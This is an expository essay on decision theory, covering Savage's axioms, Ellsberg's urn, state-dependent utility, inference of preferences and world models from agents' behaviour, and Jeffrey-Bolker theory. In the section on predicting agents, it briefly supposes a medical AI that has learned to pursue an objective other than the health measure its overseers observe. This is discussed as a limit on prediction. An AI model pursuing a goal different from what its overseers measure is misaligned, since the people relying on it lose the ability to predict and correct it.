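Savage used the sure-thing principle to ensure that the comparisons also add up as probabilities do. If two acts have the same consequence whenever a certain event occurs, the preference between them shouldn't depend on what that consequence is. Suppose you prefer a ticket on one horse to a ticket on another, and both tickets are worthless if the organisers cancel the race. If the organisers now promise everyone $5 in that case, you should still prefer the same ticket. For bets, the principle implies that if you would rather bet on A than on B, you would also rather bet on "A or C" than on "B or C", where C is incompatible with both A and B.

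The principle does much the same work as independence in the VNM theorem. Savage had seven axioms altogether, which also require, among other things, that preferences between acts are complete and transitive and that the event you prefer to bet on doesn't depend on the prize. From these he derived a single probability function P over events, and a utility function u that is unique except for its zero and unit. The agent prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. For an act f with finitely many possible consequences c, this is

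EU(f) = Σ P(f leads to c) × u(c).

In Thoma's example, the utilities are 200 for a year afloat without damage, 20 for a year afloat with damage, and 100 for life as usual. With a credence of 1/2 that the boat is seaworthy, going has an expected utility of 110 and staying has 100. Going is the better choice as long as the credence is above 4/9. Savage adds a way to derive both the credence and the utilities from the person's preferences. He regarded them as ways of representing those preferences. On that view, someone whose preferences break the axioms may not have subjective probabilities.

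### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, looked for reasonable people whose preferences do break them. His best-known example is an urn containing 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and you have to choose between bets 1 and 2, and then between bets 3 and 4:

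| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The most common answers were bet 1 over bet 2 and bet 4 over bet 3. In each case, people chose the bet with a known chance of winning, which was one in three for bet 1 and two in three for bet 4.

These choices violate the sure-thing principle, because the only difference between the two pairs is what both bets pay on yellow. No probability for black fits both choices either. Someone who prefers bet 1 must think black less likely than red, and so give it a probability below 1/3. Someone who prefers bet 4 must think "black or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow". Since yellow is in both, they must think black more likely than red, and so give it a probability above 1/3.

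Ellsberg put his questions to seminar audiences that included many leading decision theorists, and gave them time to reconsider. Some never violated Savage's axioms. Howard Raiffa tended to violate them and felt guilty about it. Others stood by their answers after seeing the conflict, including Savage himself when Ellsberg tested him in 1958. The questions were hypothetical and the group was small and unusual, so we can't tell from the answers how common such preferences are. But they do support the claim in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) that in some situations many reasonable people "neither wish nor tend to conform" to the axioms.

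The Allais puzzle also involves people who break an independence condition, but it threatens the idea that people have probabilities less. *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (1992) observes that the classical derivations all relied on some form of independence, and tries to separate what people believe from how they feel about risk. Someone with Allais's preferences can have perfectly good credences and an unusual attitude to risk. Such an attitude won't explain the answers about the urn, because each bet there has only two prizes, and anyone who prefers $100 to nothing will want the better chance of $100, however they feel about risk.

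These choices can lose money, depending on how one makes them. Suppose a single draw settles both bets. Bets 1 and 4 together pay exactly $100 whatever the colour, and so do bets 2 and 3, so choosing the first pair loses nothing. But someone who starts with bets 2 and 3 and pays $1 to exchange each for the bet they prefer has followed a dominated strategy, because they have spent $2 to get the same $100. Someone who considers both exchanges together can keep the $2, much as the ice-cream buyer can avoid a simple money pump by looking ahead.

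Ellsberg described such situations as ambiguous and proposed a decision rule for them that uses a set of probabilities instead of just one.

### Horse races and roulette wheels

Two years after Ellsberg's paper, the statistician Francis Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann published a derivation of probabilities that was simpler than Savage's and, unlike his, allowed some chances to be given from the start. In notes on their paper for the forum LessWrong, JonahS explains that they distinguished roulette lotteries, which have "physical" probabilities, from horse lotteries, for which no such probabilities are available. He found them vague about what makes a probability physical. An act in their theory is a horse lottery whose prizes are tickets for roulette lotteries. For example, a ticket might give you a 50% chance of a holiday if a horse called Juniper wins, and a 20% chance if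 she loses.

This provides a systematic version of the second commenter's method. To measure your credence that Juniper will win, compare a ticket that gives you the holiday if she wins and nothing otherwise with a roulette ticket that gives you the holiday with a known probability. Suppose you would rather have the horse ticket when that probability is 30%, would rather have the roulette ticket when it is 40%, and are indifferent at 35%. Your credence in Juniper is then 0.35. We can now work out what the more complicated ticket is worth to you:

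0.35 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.305.

You should therefore prefer it to a 30% chance of the holiday, but not to a 31% chance.

Anscombe and Aumann also closed the gap that the second commenter had left, by applying the independence axiom to horse tickets as well as roulette tickets. Another of Ellsberg's examples shows how this works. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people preferred to bet on the first urn, whichever colour won. Suppose one of them is offered a ticket that wins a prize if a ball drawn from the second urn is red, and considers it as good as a 40% chance of the prize. They value a ticket on black the same way. Now let a fair coin decide which of the two tickets they get. By independence, we can replace each ticket with its equivalent, so the arrangement is worth a 40% chance. But whatever colour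 the ball is, there is a 50% chance that the coin has given them the winning ticket, so the arrangement is also worth a 50% chance. Nobody who wants the prize can value the arrangement at both 40% and 50%. The same reasoning rules out 60% for each colour, and any other pair of probabilities that doesn't sum to 1.

So a single source of agreed chances is enough to derive probabilities if independence holds for bets on events without agreed chances. People with Ellsberg's preferences can reasonably deny that it does. They dislike depending on the unknown mixture of balls, and the coin removes that dependence, so they may well prefer the coin toss to either ticket. The argument also assumes that they don't care whether the coin lands before or after the draw.

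### What the derivations assume

All these methods start from a fixed list of states. If the Berkeley passenger has considered only that the taxi may arrive or break down, they have no preferences about bets on whether the Bay Bridge will close, and we can't use the theorems to predict what they would do if they heard that it had. Savage's theory also requires that the agent's choice have no influence on which state occurs. This condition fails if choosing to live on a boat makes someone more likely to keep it seaworthy. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later developed an alternative that uses probabilities conditional on the act.

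Savage also needed constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. Someone can hand you $100 whatever the weather, but many other consequences are impossible in some states. Thoma points out that Savage would need an act that makes you very happy even if the apocalypse happens tomorrow. Anscombe and Aumann likewise needed each prize to be available in every state.

The agent must have preferences over all such acts, possible or not. In the boat example, two states and three consequences yield nine acts, only two of which are real options. One of the other seven gives storm damage if the boat is seaworthy and a trouble-free year if it isn't. With ten states and five consequences there are nearly ten million acts. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage doesn't need the probabilities to be given, but he requires at least as many hypothetical preferences as they did. A year's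 log of taxi rides would contain hardly any of them, so his theory fails the applicability test too.

Finally, these theories assume that a consequence is worth the same to the agent in every state. In Anscombe and Aumann's proof, the four VNM axioms, applied to horse tickets, yield only a separate utility scale for each state, with the utilities added across states. A further axiom requires the agent to rank roulette lotteries the same way in every state it thinks possible. The scales can then differ only in their zero points and the size of their units, and the relative sizes of the units become the probabilities. For example, if the difference between winning and losing a prize counts for 3 units when it rains and 2 when it doesn't, the theorem assigns rain a probability of 3/5. But someone who thought rain and no rain equally likely, and cared one and a half times as much about the prize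 when it rained, would make the same choices.

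## Telling beliefs apart from values

The ambiguity in the rain example doesn't depend on its numbers. Take an agent with a credence of 0.5 in each of two states, for whom a consequence c has utility u(c) in either state. If an act leads to consequence a in the first state and b in the second, its expected utility is

0.5u(a) + 0.5u(b).

Now take an agent with credences of 0.8 and 0.2, for whom every consequence has utility 0.625u in the first state and 2.5u in the second. For this agent, the same act has an expected utility of

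0.8 × 0.625u(a) + 0.2 × 2.5u(b) = 0.5u(a) + 0.5u(b).

The two agents rank all acts identically, so no choice between acts can tell them apart, even though only one thinks the first state is four times as likely as the second.

Even a complete ranking of acts therefore determines only the product of probability and utility in each state. We can replace the credences p with any others, q, that are positive in the same states without changing the ranking, as long as we also multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s). We can also add a different constant to the utilities in each state, since that changes every act's expected utility by the same amount.

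The probability function in Savage's theorem is unique only among representations in which utility doesn't vary with the state. His axioms can't guarantee that utility is constant in this way. They require the agent to rank consequences the same way in every state, but the second agent meets that requirement, because multiplying utilities by a positive number doesn't change their order. Since the two agents have the same preferences, any axiom about preferences between acts that holds for one holds for the other. The constant utility function is therefore a convention. It does no harm when we only want to predict more choices between the same acts, because the products of probability and utility are enough for that, but it can mislead us about what the agent believes.

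### When the same money is worth more

Life insurance is an example of state-dependent utility. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 1% chance of dying this year, and that an extra dollar would be worth three times as much to the family without the parent's income. For small sums, a dollar paid on death has a weight of 0.01 × 3, or 0.03, and a dollar paid on survival has a weight of 0.99. The parent will therefore give up about 3 cents on survival to get a dollar on death. An onlooker who assumes that a dollar is worth the same either way will infer a credence in death of 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.99), or about 2.9%. Someone with no dependants may not care what happens to their money after they die. They won't pay anything for life insurance, so the onlooker will infer that their credence in their own death is zero.

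Robert Aumann described a similar case in a 1971 letter to Savage. A man thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving an operation, but would rather win money if she survives than if a fair coin lands heads, because money would mean little to him without her. Someone inferring his beliefs from this choice would wrongly conclude that he thinks her chance is better than even.

New evidence may not help tell beliefs apart from values. Someone who really has a credence of 2.9% in dying, and values a dollar the same whether they live or die, makes the same choices as the parent. If the two agree about how strongly a medical test result points towards death, they will still make the same choices after seeing it, because Bayes' rule multiplies their products of probability and value by the same factors.

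The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that it can be unclear which prizes to treat as constant in value. Their example involved two currencies with an uncertain exchange rate. To take simple numbers, suppose a pound will be worth either $1 or $2, and an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning a dollar in the second. If we treat the dollar as constant, the agent thinks the two rates equally likely. But the agent is also indifferent between winning £2 in the first case and £1 in the second, since each is worth $2. If we treat the pound as constant, the agent's credence in the second rate is 2/3. The agent's preferences therefore give a unique probability only once we choose which currency to treat as constant. Their 2011 paper, *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, examined how the currency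 in which people settle their losses affects the ranking of statistical decisions.

### What would separate them

The proposed remedies all need something besides a ranking of Savage's acts. In 1983 the economist Edi Karni, with David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, suggested using preferences under imagined probabilities. We would ask the parent to suppose that the chance of dying this year is 50%. If they would then give up $3 on survival to get $1 on death, a dollar on death must be worth three times as much to them as a dollar on survival, because the two outcomes are assumed to be equally likely. Dividing the real trade-off, 3 cents to the dollar, by three gives odds of about 1 to 99, so the parent's credence in dying is 1%.

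The 1990 paper on currencies offered a related remedy, in which an imaginary experiment determines both the prize and the state. The parent might have to compare lotteries whose outcomes include "you die and your family gets $100,000". No insurer sells these lotteries, so we have to ask people which they would prefer and can't infer the answers from their behaviour.

Jacques Drèze, another economist, and Karni in later work took a different approach by considering agents who can influence which state occurs. This drops one of Savage's assumptions, but the choices can be real ones. Suppose a patient can accept or refuse a treatment, and we find an insurance contract with treatment and another without it that the patient considers equally good. We then add money to both. An extra $2,000 on death with treatment turns out to balance an extra $1,000 on death without it, so the patient must think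 death twice as likely without treatment. Likewise, an extra $8,000 on survival with treatment balances an extra $9,000 without it, so survival is 8/9 as likely without treatment. If p is the patient's credence in dying with treatment, then

2p + (8/9)(1 − p) = 1,

and p is 0.1. We never had to compare a dollar on death with a dollar on survival. The method does assume that the treatment changes the probabilities without changing what money is worth to the patient in either state, which may be false if it has serious side effects.

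Relaxing the other axioms doesn't remove the problem. Neth's *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (2023) shows how to assign credences to people who have some irrational preferences. Like Savage, Neth starts from comparisons between bets on different events. But unless winning is worth the same to you in either weather, being indifferent between a bet on sun and a bet on rain doesn't show that you think sun and rain equally likely.

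### Agents who may choose badly

So far we have assumed the onlooker knows that the agent maximises expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model an agent as a reward function together with a "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. They also suppose that the onlooker knows the environment and the agent's entire policy, so further observation can't teach the onlooker anything.

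Even then, every reward function fits the policy, because for each one there is a planner that turns it into exactly what the agent does. For example, a taxi passenger who rides from every city may love riding and choose well, may hate riding and always do what they like least, or may not care about anything and ride out of habit. Someone who wants to help the passenger needs to know which of these is true. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible amount.

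When too many explanations fit, the usual response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Applying a planner to a reward function that together fit the policy produces that policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But all three explanations of the passenger can be almost that simple. Given the policy, a short instruction can specify a planner that ignores rewards and follows it. Another short instruction can specify a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. The same trick makes "maximises some utility function" vacuous. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner produces the passenger who hates riding.

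The sign reversal can also be applied to a sensible explanation. Suppose a person's real values and biases explain their behaviour. The opposite values, combined with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever values it is given, explain that behaviour equally well, and the explanation is only slightly longer.

The "little" here includes a constant that depends on the programming language. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of ten bits would favour the shorter explanation by about a thousand to one. Simplicity might therefore at least get the sign right. But it wouldn't help if the sensible explanation is much longer than the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is likely but offer it only as a conjecture. They argue that a sensible account of human bias must be detailed enough to explain, for example, why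 irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so any particular account includes judgements that don't come from the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we have to add "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they fall short. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives. Researchers can also assume something about how an agent improves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an onlooker watching someone who is still learning to act well. For example, the onlooker may assume that the learner's average shortfall from the best fixed behaviour tends to zero. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the learner's reward under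 such assumptions, and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

### Recovering a model of the world from a policy

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods for inferring preferences from choices over time. In general, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and choices alone don't determine both rewards and beliefs. But knowing what an agent wants makes it possible to identify what it believes. Tennis is a convenient case, because we can safely assume that a server wants to win the point.

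*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. The agent is a policy that takes a goal as an input, so we can ask what it would do given different goals. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. A world model here means an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that action a in state s leads to state s′.

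The method resembles offering bets at different odds. Suppose the passenger starts in Berkeley, and we want to know the chance that a taxi from San Francisco reaches San Jose, which is really 0.9. We set a goal that the passenger can achieve in either of two ways:

- start by staying put, and then have at most k of the next ten rides from San Francisco succeed;
- start by riding, and then have more than k of them succeed.

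The passenger can make the ten attempts by going round the loop repeatedly. When k is 8, the two ways have probabilities of 0.26 and 0.74, so a competent passenger starts by riding. When k is 9, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so the passenger should stay put. The switch at 9 out of 10 suggests that the chance of success is about 0.9.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state is reachable from every other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the state and doesn't randomise. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If P is the true transition probability, then the estimate obtained from the policy is off by at most

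√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the taxi, with a depth of n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this error is about 0.045. If δ is 0.9, meaning the agent may do ten times worse than the best policy, the error is still only 0.13, and it falls to about 0.013 at a depth of 10,001.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues show that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its policy puts no useful bound on the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal for every goal concerning the next step. They tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

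This separates probability from utility by fixing the goal, so that success counts the same whichever way the agent achieves it. Repetition also gives some protection if that isn't quite true. Suppose the passenger cares three times as much about succeeding by the second route. They may then choose that route even if it has only a third of the first route's chance of success. This is like having a δ of 2/3, and the error still vanishes as n grows. In the life-insurance case, the same factor of three directly distorted the inferred credence, and repetition can't correct it because the parent's death can't be repeated.

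The theorem is about the true environment, whereas Savage's is about the agent's own beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that we can instead assume the agent performs well according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, accurate or not, with the same error bound. This requires much less than Savage's complete ranking of acts, but still requires answers to many hypothetical questions. We can put those questions to a computer program that accepts goals as inputs, but not to a passenger we can only watch.

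### When the agent can't see the state

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent sees only a signal of the state, as the passenger does in the fog. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to this case and to agents that randomise. Randomising agents need a δ below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two routes already achieves at least half the best chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. For goals of depth 2n + 1, the error is at most

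√[2P(1 − P)L / n] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

The same bound holds if the agent sees only signals, even if every state looks alike. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals are still about the true states and there is no time limit. A passenger who can't see anything can wander at random until they have made enough attempts, and needs knowledge only for the first decision, between the two routes. Cifuentes points out that an agent could achieve such a goal without realising it. If the goals are instead about what the agent observes, and everything looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so we can't recover them.

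In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what an agent must remember to predict its future observations well. Different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so predicting well doesn't reveal the true transition probabilities. But if a future observation is likely after one history and unlikely after another, an agent that bets well on it can't treat the two histories alike. In the fog example, the passenger's memory must distinguish a history that makes San Francisco likely from one that makes it unlikely, if the difference affects the bets. Even-odds bets show only whether the agent thinks an outcome is more likely than not, so recovering the probabilities it assigns requires bets with a range of thresholds.

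For environments the agent can see, Nayebi also replaces the requirement that the agent be competent at every goal with a limit, d, on its average shortfall. One version of his bound on the average error is 1.73/√n + 1.5d, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Limiting the average is more realistic, since capable agents fail at some things, but unlike the bound of Richens and colleagues, this one goes to zero as the goals get deeper only if d does too. All these results assume that someone tells the agent its goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes that assumption, so the agent has to get any information about the task from its own history and hold it in memory.

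### Predicting choices in a new setting

Recovering an agent's model of one environment may not be enough to predict what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an onlooker can predict under generous assumptions. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on the others, and that the onlooker can see the utility of each result. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in the environment where the onlooker has watched it.

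The main example is a medical AI choosing between two treatments. In 40% of patients, blood pressure is at a certain level. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 works for half of them. Doctors then give everyone a second drug that sets their blood pressure to that level. The past data don't show how the other 60% would respond, so the AI may believe that each treatment would work for anywhere from none to all of them. It could therefore expect treatment 1 to succeed in anything from 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 in anything from 20% to 80%. Treatment 1's expected success rate minus treatment 0's could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so the onlooker can't rule out either choice.

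The general theorem states exactly when an onlooker can rule out a decision after an intervention of this kind. When the AI has no other information about the patient, the onlooker can rule out a treatment if and only if its highest success rate compatible with the data is below the lowest such rate for the other treatment. If 90% of patients already had the relevant blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would succeed in at least 90% of patients and treatment 0 in at most 55%. The onlooker could then be sure that the AI wouldn't choose treatment 0. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and the onlooker doesn't know what the AI thinks the change is, the onlooker can't rule out either treatment from the AI's past behaviour.

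Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumptions. In one version of the example, the difference lies between −0.4 and 0.8 under the original assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. The AI may also have learned to pursue something other than the health measure the onlooker sees. If at least 90% of the successes on the onlooker's measure are also successes on the AI's own, the difference lies between −0.64 and 0.82. If the onlooker knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the difference could be anything from −1 to 1, however long the onlooker has watched.

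## Outcomes that overlap

In the theories described so far, exactly one item on the list of outcomes comes true, which is why the probabilities in a VNM lottery sum to 1. But the descriptions people use in ordinary life often overlap. Suppose you enter a raffle at an outdoor fair, with a 20% chance of winning the prize, a 40% chance of rain, and a 10% chance of both. If we list the outcomes as "I win the prize", "it rains" and "neither", their probabilities are 20%, 40% and 50%. These add up to 110% because the 10% chance of winning in the rain is counted twice. This list isn't a lottery, so the VNM axioms don't apply to it.

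You can turn it into a lottery by listing the four combinations of prize and rain, since only one of them can occur. But then you need to know how good each combination is, and that may depend on other things you are unsure of.

### What exclusive outcomes do for the VNM theorem

Exclusivity also supports the independence axiom. HET Website's *The Early Debates* gives an example with two travel agencies. One offers a chance of a ticket to Paris, the other offers the same chance of a ticket to London, and both otherwise give you vouchers for London theatres. If you prefer Paris to London, the vouchers give you no reason to switch to the second agency, even though they would be useful in London, because you get them only if you don't get the ticket.

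According to Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated independence as an axiom. They assumed it implicitly when they applied probabilities to whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of to the lotteries themselves. Other economists made the axiom explicit around 1950. Paul Samuelson had doubts about it at first, but brooding on the "magic words" *mutually exclusive* won him over.

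The statistician Herman Wold raised the case of lottery tickets that pay out weekly quantities of milk and wine, which people can have together. The usual answer, as with a pair of gloves, is to treat each combination of quantities as a single outcome, so that only one outcome can occur.

Selden (2013), in *Univariate Versus Bivariate Strong Independence*, shows that an agent can satisfy independence for each good separately and still violate it for the two together. For a simpler example than his, suppose someone values a gamble by multiplying the chance of getting a left glove by the chance of getting a right one. If they are sure of one glove, they rank gambles on the other by its probability, just as an expected-utility maximiser would. But they value a coin toss between a left glove and a right glove at ½ × ½, or ¼, even though they consider either glove alone worthless. Their mistake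 is to use the probability of each glove and ignore the probability of getting both.

### Preferences between propositions

In Richard Jeffrey's theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized in the 1960s, an agent has preferences between propositions, such as "I win the prize" or "it rains", so the theory doesn't need a list of exclusive outcomes. We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so two propositions overlap if they share some worlds. Acts, states and consequences are all propositions in this theory, and each has a probability and a desirability.

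Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, doubts that there is a principled point at which to stop adding detail to an outcome, except perhaps at complete possible worlds. One of Savage's examples of a consequence was a refreshing swim with friends. But how good the swim is depends on how likely you are to get cramp, and how bad it is to swim and get cramp depends on how likely you are to drown. For a practical decision, we can stop at some convenient point and treat what we have as an outcome.

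In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if the proposition *were* true. If A can be true in the incompatible ways A₁, A₂ and so on, then

Des(A) = Σ Des(Aᵢ) × P(Aᵢ given A).

Suppose the raffle looks like this to you:

| | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Prize and rain | 0.1 | 6 |
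| Prize without rain | 0.1 | 10 |
| Rain without prize | 0.3 | −2 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 |

If you win, it is equally likely to be wet or dry, so "prize" is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8. If it rains, there is a one in four chance that you also win, so "rain" is worth ¼ × 6 + ¾ × (−2) = 0. "Prize or rain" covers the first three rows, which have a total probability of 0.5, so it is worth

(0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2)) / 0.5 = 2.

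If we treated "prize" and "rain" as though they couldn't both be true, we would instead get

(0.2 × 8 + 0.4 × 0) / (0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 2.67.

This is too high because it counts winning in the rain twice, and winning in the rain is better than the average outcome in which "prize or rain" is true. We correct this by subtracting 0.1 × 6 from the numerator and 0.1 from the denominator, which gives 2 again. We couldn't have done so knowing only the probabilities and desirabilities of "prize" and "rain". The same difficulty affects anyone who elicits preferences by asking about short descriptions, as researchers do with people and language models.

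In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a proposition doesn't depend on how we divide it up, provided that the parts don't overlap. For example, we can split "prize or rain" into "rain", which has probability 0.4 and is worth 0, and "prize without rain", which has probability 0.1 and is worth 10. The weighted average is still 2. Thoma notes that Savage's theory lacks this feature. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent who uses coarse descriptions reaches the same decision as one who uses detailed descriptions, as long as the coarse ones have the right values.

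### Averaging and impartiality

Bolker's theorem derives these probabilities and desirabilities from an agent's preferences. As in the VNM theorem, the preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, though continuity takes a different form. They must also satisfy two other axioms.

Averaging applies to two propositions, A and B, that can't both be true. If you prefer A to B, then "A or B" must rank strictly between them, and if you are indifferent, then "A or B" must be as good as each. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of two museums in Los Angeles. If you would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty, then visiting one or the other should be better than visiting the Getty and worse than visiting the Museum of Jurassic Technology.

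The restriction to incompatible propositions is necessary. Suppose you have a 10% chance of getting only a left glove, a 10% chance of getting only a right glove, and a 10% chance of getting both. A pair is worth 10 and a single glove 0. Then "I get a left glove" and "I get a right glove" are each worth 5, but "I get at least one glove" is worth only about 3.3. This isn't irrational, because someone who has at least one glove is less likely to have a pair than someone who has a left glove.

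Averaging is much weaker than independence. In the VNM theorem, we can mix two lotteries in any proportions, but in Jeffrey's theory, propositions keep their own probabilities when we join them with "or". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, averaging doesn't directly conflict with the usual choices in the Allais paradox.

The impartiality axiom is less intuitive. It concerns a test of whether an agent thinks two equally good propositions are equally likely. Suppose you are expecting one item of post, with a 20% chance of a letter from Ann, a 60% chance of a letter from Bob, and a 20% chance of a bill. A letter from either friend is worth 8 and a bill is worth 0. Then "Ann's letter or the bill" is worth 4, while "Bob's letter or the bill" is worth 6, because Bob's letter is more likely and so brings the average closer to 8. If you were indifferent between these combinations,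 we could infer that you thought the two letters equally likely. Impartiality requires the test to have the same result whichever third proposition we use in place of the bill, as long as it is incompatible with both letters and not exactly as good as they are.

Jeffrey admitted that this axiom is "there because we need it". Broome finds it unsatisfactory that we can explain the test only by assuming that desirabilities are averages, which the theorem is supposed to prove. He adds that Savage's theory has the same weakness, since Savage assumes that the event you prefer to bet on doesn't depend on the prize.

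Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, explains how much work impartiality does. With averaging and continuity alone, we can find a function J(x, A) that increases with the number x and adds up over incompatible propositions. The desirability of A is the value of x that makes J equal to zero. Impartiality then ensures that J can take the form

J(x, A) = xP(A) − v(A),

where v(A) is the probability of A multiplied by its desirability. For "prize", this is 0.2x − 1.6, which is zero when x is 8. Without impartiality, we can still give every proposition a number that respects the agent's preferences, but we may not be able to separate that number into a probability and a value. Bolker leaves it as an open question whether there is an interesting decision theory with weaker assumptions.

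The theorem also requires a rich set of propositions. The set must be closed under "not" and under "or", including an "or" that joins infinitely many propositions. It must also be atomless, meaning that any proposition that could be true divides into narrower ones that could also be true. The four rows of the raffle table don't meet this condition, but we can add an endless series of coin tosses and divide "prize and rain" into "prize, rain and heads" and "prize, rain and tails", and so on. If the agent's preferences over such a set satisfy the axioms, there is a probability function P and a function v, both of which add up over incompatible propositions, such that

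A ≽ B if and only if v(A)/P(A) ≥ v(B)/P(B).

Propositions with zero probability are excluded from the ranking. If B had no chance of being true, "A or B" would be as good as A, which would violate averaging whenever A was better than B.

One attraction of Jeffrey's theory is that it doesn't require preferences about what the agent considers impossible. Savage's theory needs each consequence to be equally good in every state, but lemonade is better on a hot day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we then have to use consequences such as "lemonade in hot weather", and Savage's theory requires preferences about an act that produces this consequence when the weather is cold. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* also recommends Jeffrey's theory because it allows agents to have credences about their own actions. The Berkeley passenger can think it 70% likely that they will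 take the taxi, whereas Savage's theory can't assign a probability to "I take the taxi".

But an atomless set contains infinitely many propositions, so a log of taxi rides is no more useful for checking Bolker's axioms than the VNM axioms.

### How much the preferences determine

Even the whole ranking doesn't determine the agent's probabilities uniquely. Write T for the proposition that is certain to be true, such as "it will rain or it won't". Bolker proved that P′ and v′ represent the same preferences as P and v if and only if, for some numbers a, b, c and d,

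v′ = av + bP and P′ = cv + dP,

where ad − bc > 0, cv(T) + d = 1, and P′ is positive for every proposition in the ranking. Desirabilities then change from D to (aD + b)/(cD + d). When c is 0, the probabilities stay the same and the desirabilities change only in their zero and unit, as VNM utilities can. Other values of c change the probabilities as well.

For the raffle, T is worth 1, so we can take a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.2 and d = 0.8:

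| | Original probability | Original desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and rain | 0.1 | 6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Prize without rain | 0.1 | 10 | 0.28 | 3.57 |
| Rain without prize | 0.3 | −2 | 0.12 | −5 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Prize | 0.2 | 8 | 0.48 | 3.33 |
| Rain | 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Prize or rain | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.67 |

Both sets of numbers rank every proposition in the same order of preference. But under the original numbers, you think rain is twice as likely as winning, and under the new ones, you think winning is more likely. Disagreements like this are unavoidable. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a theorem implying that two probability functions on an atomless set are the same function if they order all propositions in the same way.

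Savage's theory avoids this ambiguity because it uses more preferences. Savage could ask whether you would rather receive $100 if it rains or $100 if you win the raffle, even if nobody could arrange such a payment. Jeffrey's theory leaves causal connections as the agent believes them to be, so it can't always use those comparisons.

This ambiguity is limited, because once we fix the zero and unit of desirability, only one number, c, can vary. By contrast, the ranking of Savage's acts is compatible with almost any probabilities if utility can depend on the state. In Jeffrey's theory, the preferences also fix the probability of any proposition that is exactly as good as T, and so would be neither good news nor bad news. For example, if you don't care how a coin lands, your preferences fix your credence in heads. If desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, all the probabilities are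 unique, because any value of c other than 0 would make some of them negative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other ways to restore uniqueness. James Joyce proposes adding axioms about which propositions the agent finds more likely, and Richard Bradley proposes adding "if" statements to the things the agent has preferences about. Joyce sees no reason why sensible conditions on preference alone should determine what someone believes, so he doesn't think the original theorem is defective. That is a fair reply if the question is what rationality requires, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to know whether you expect rain.

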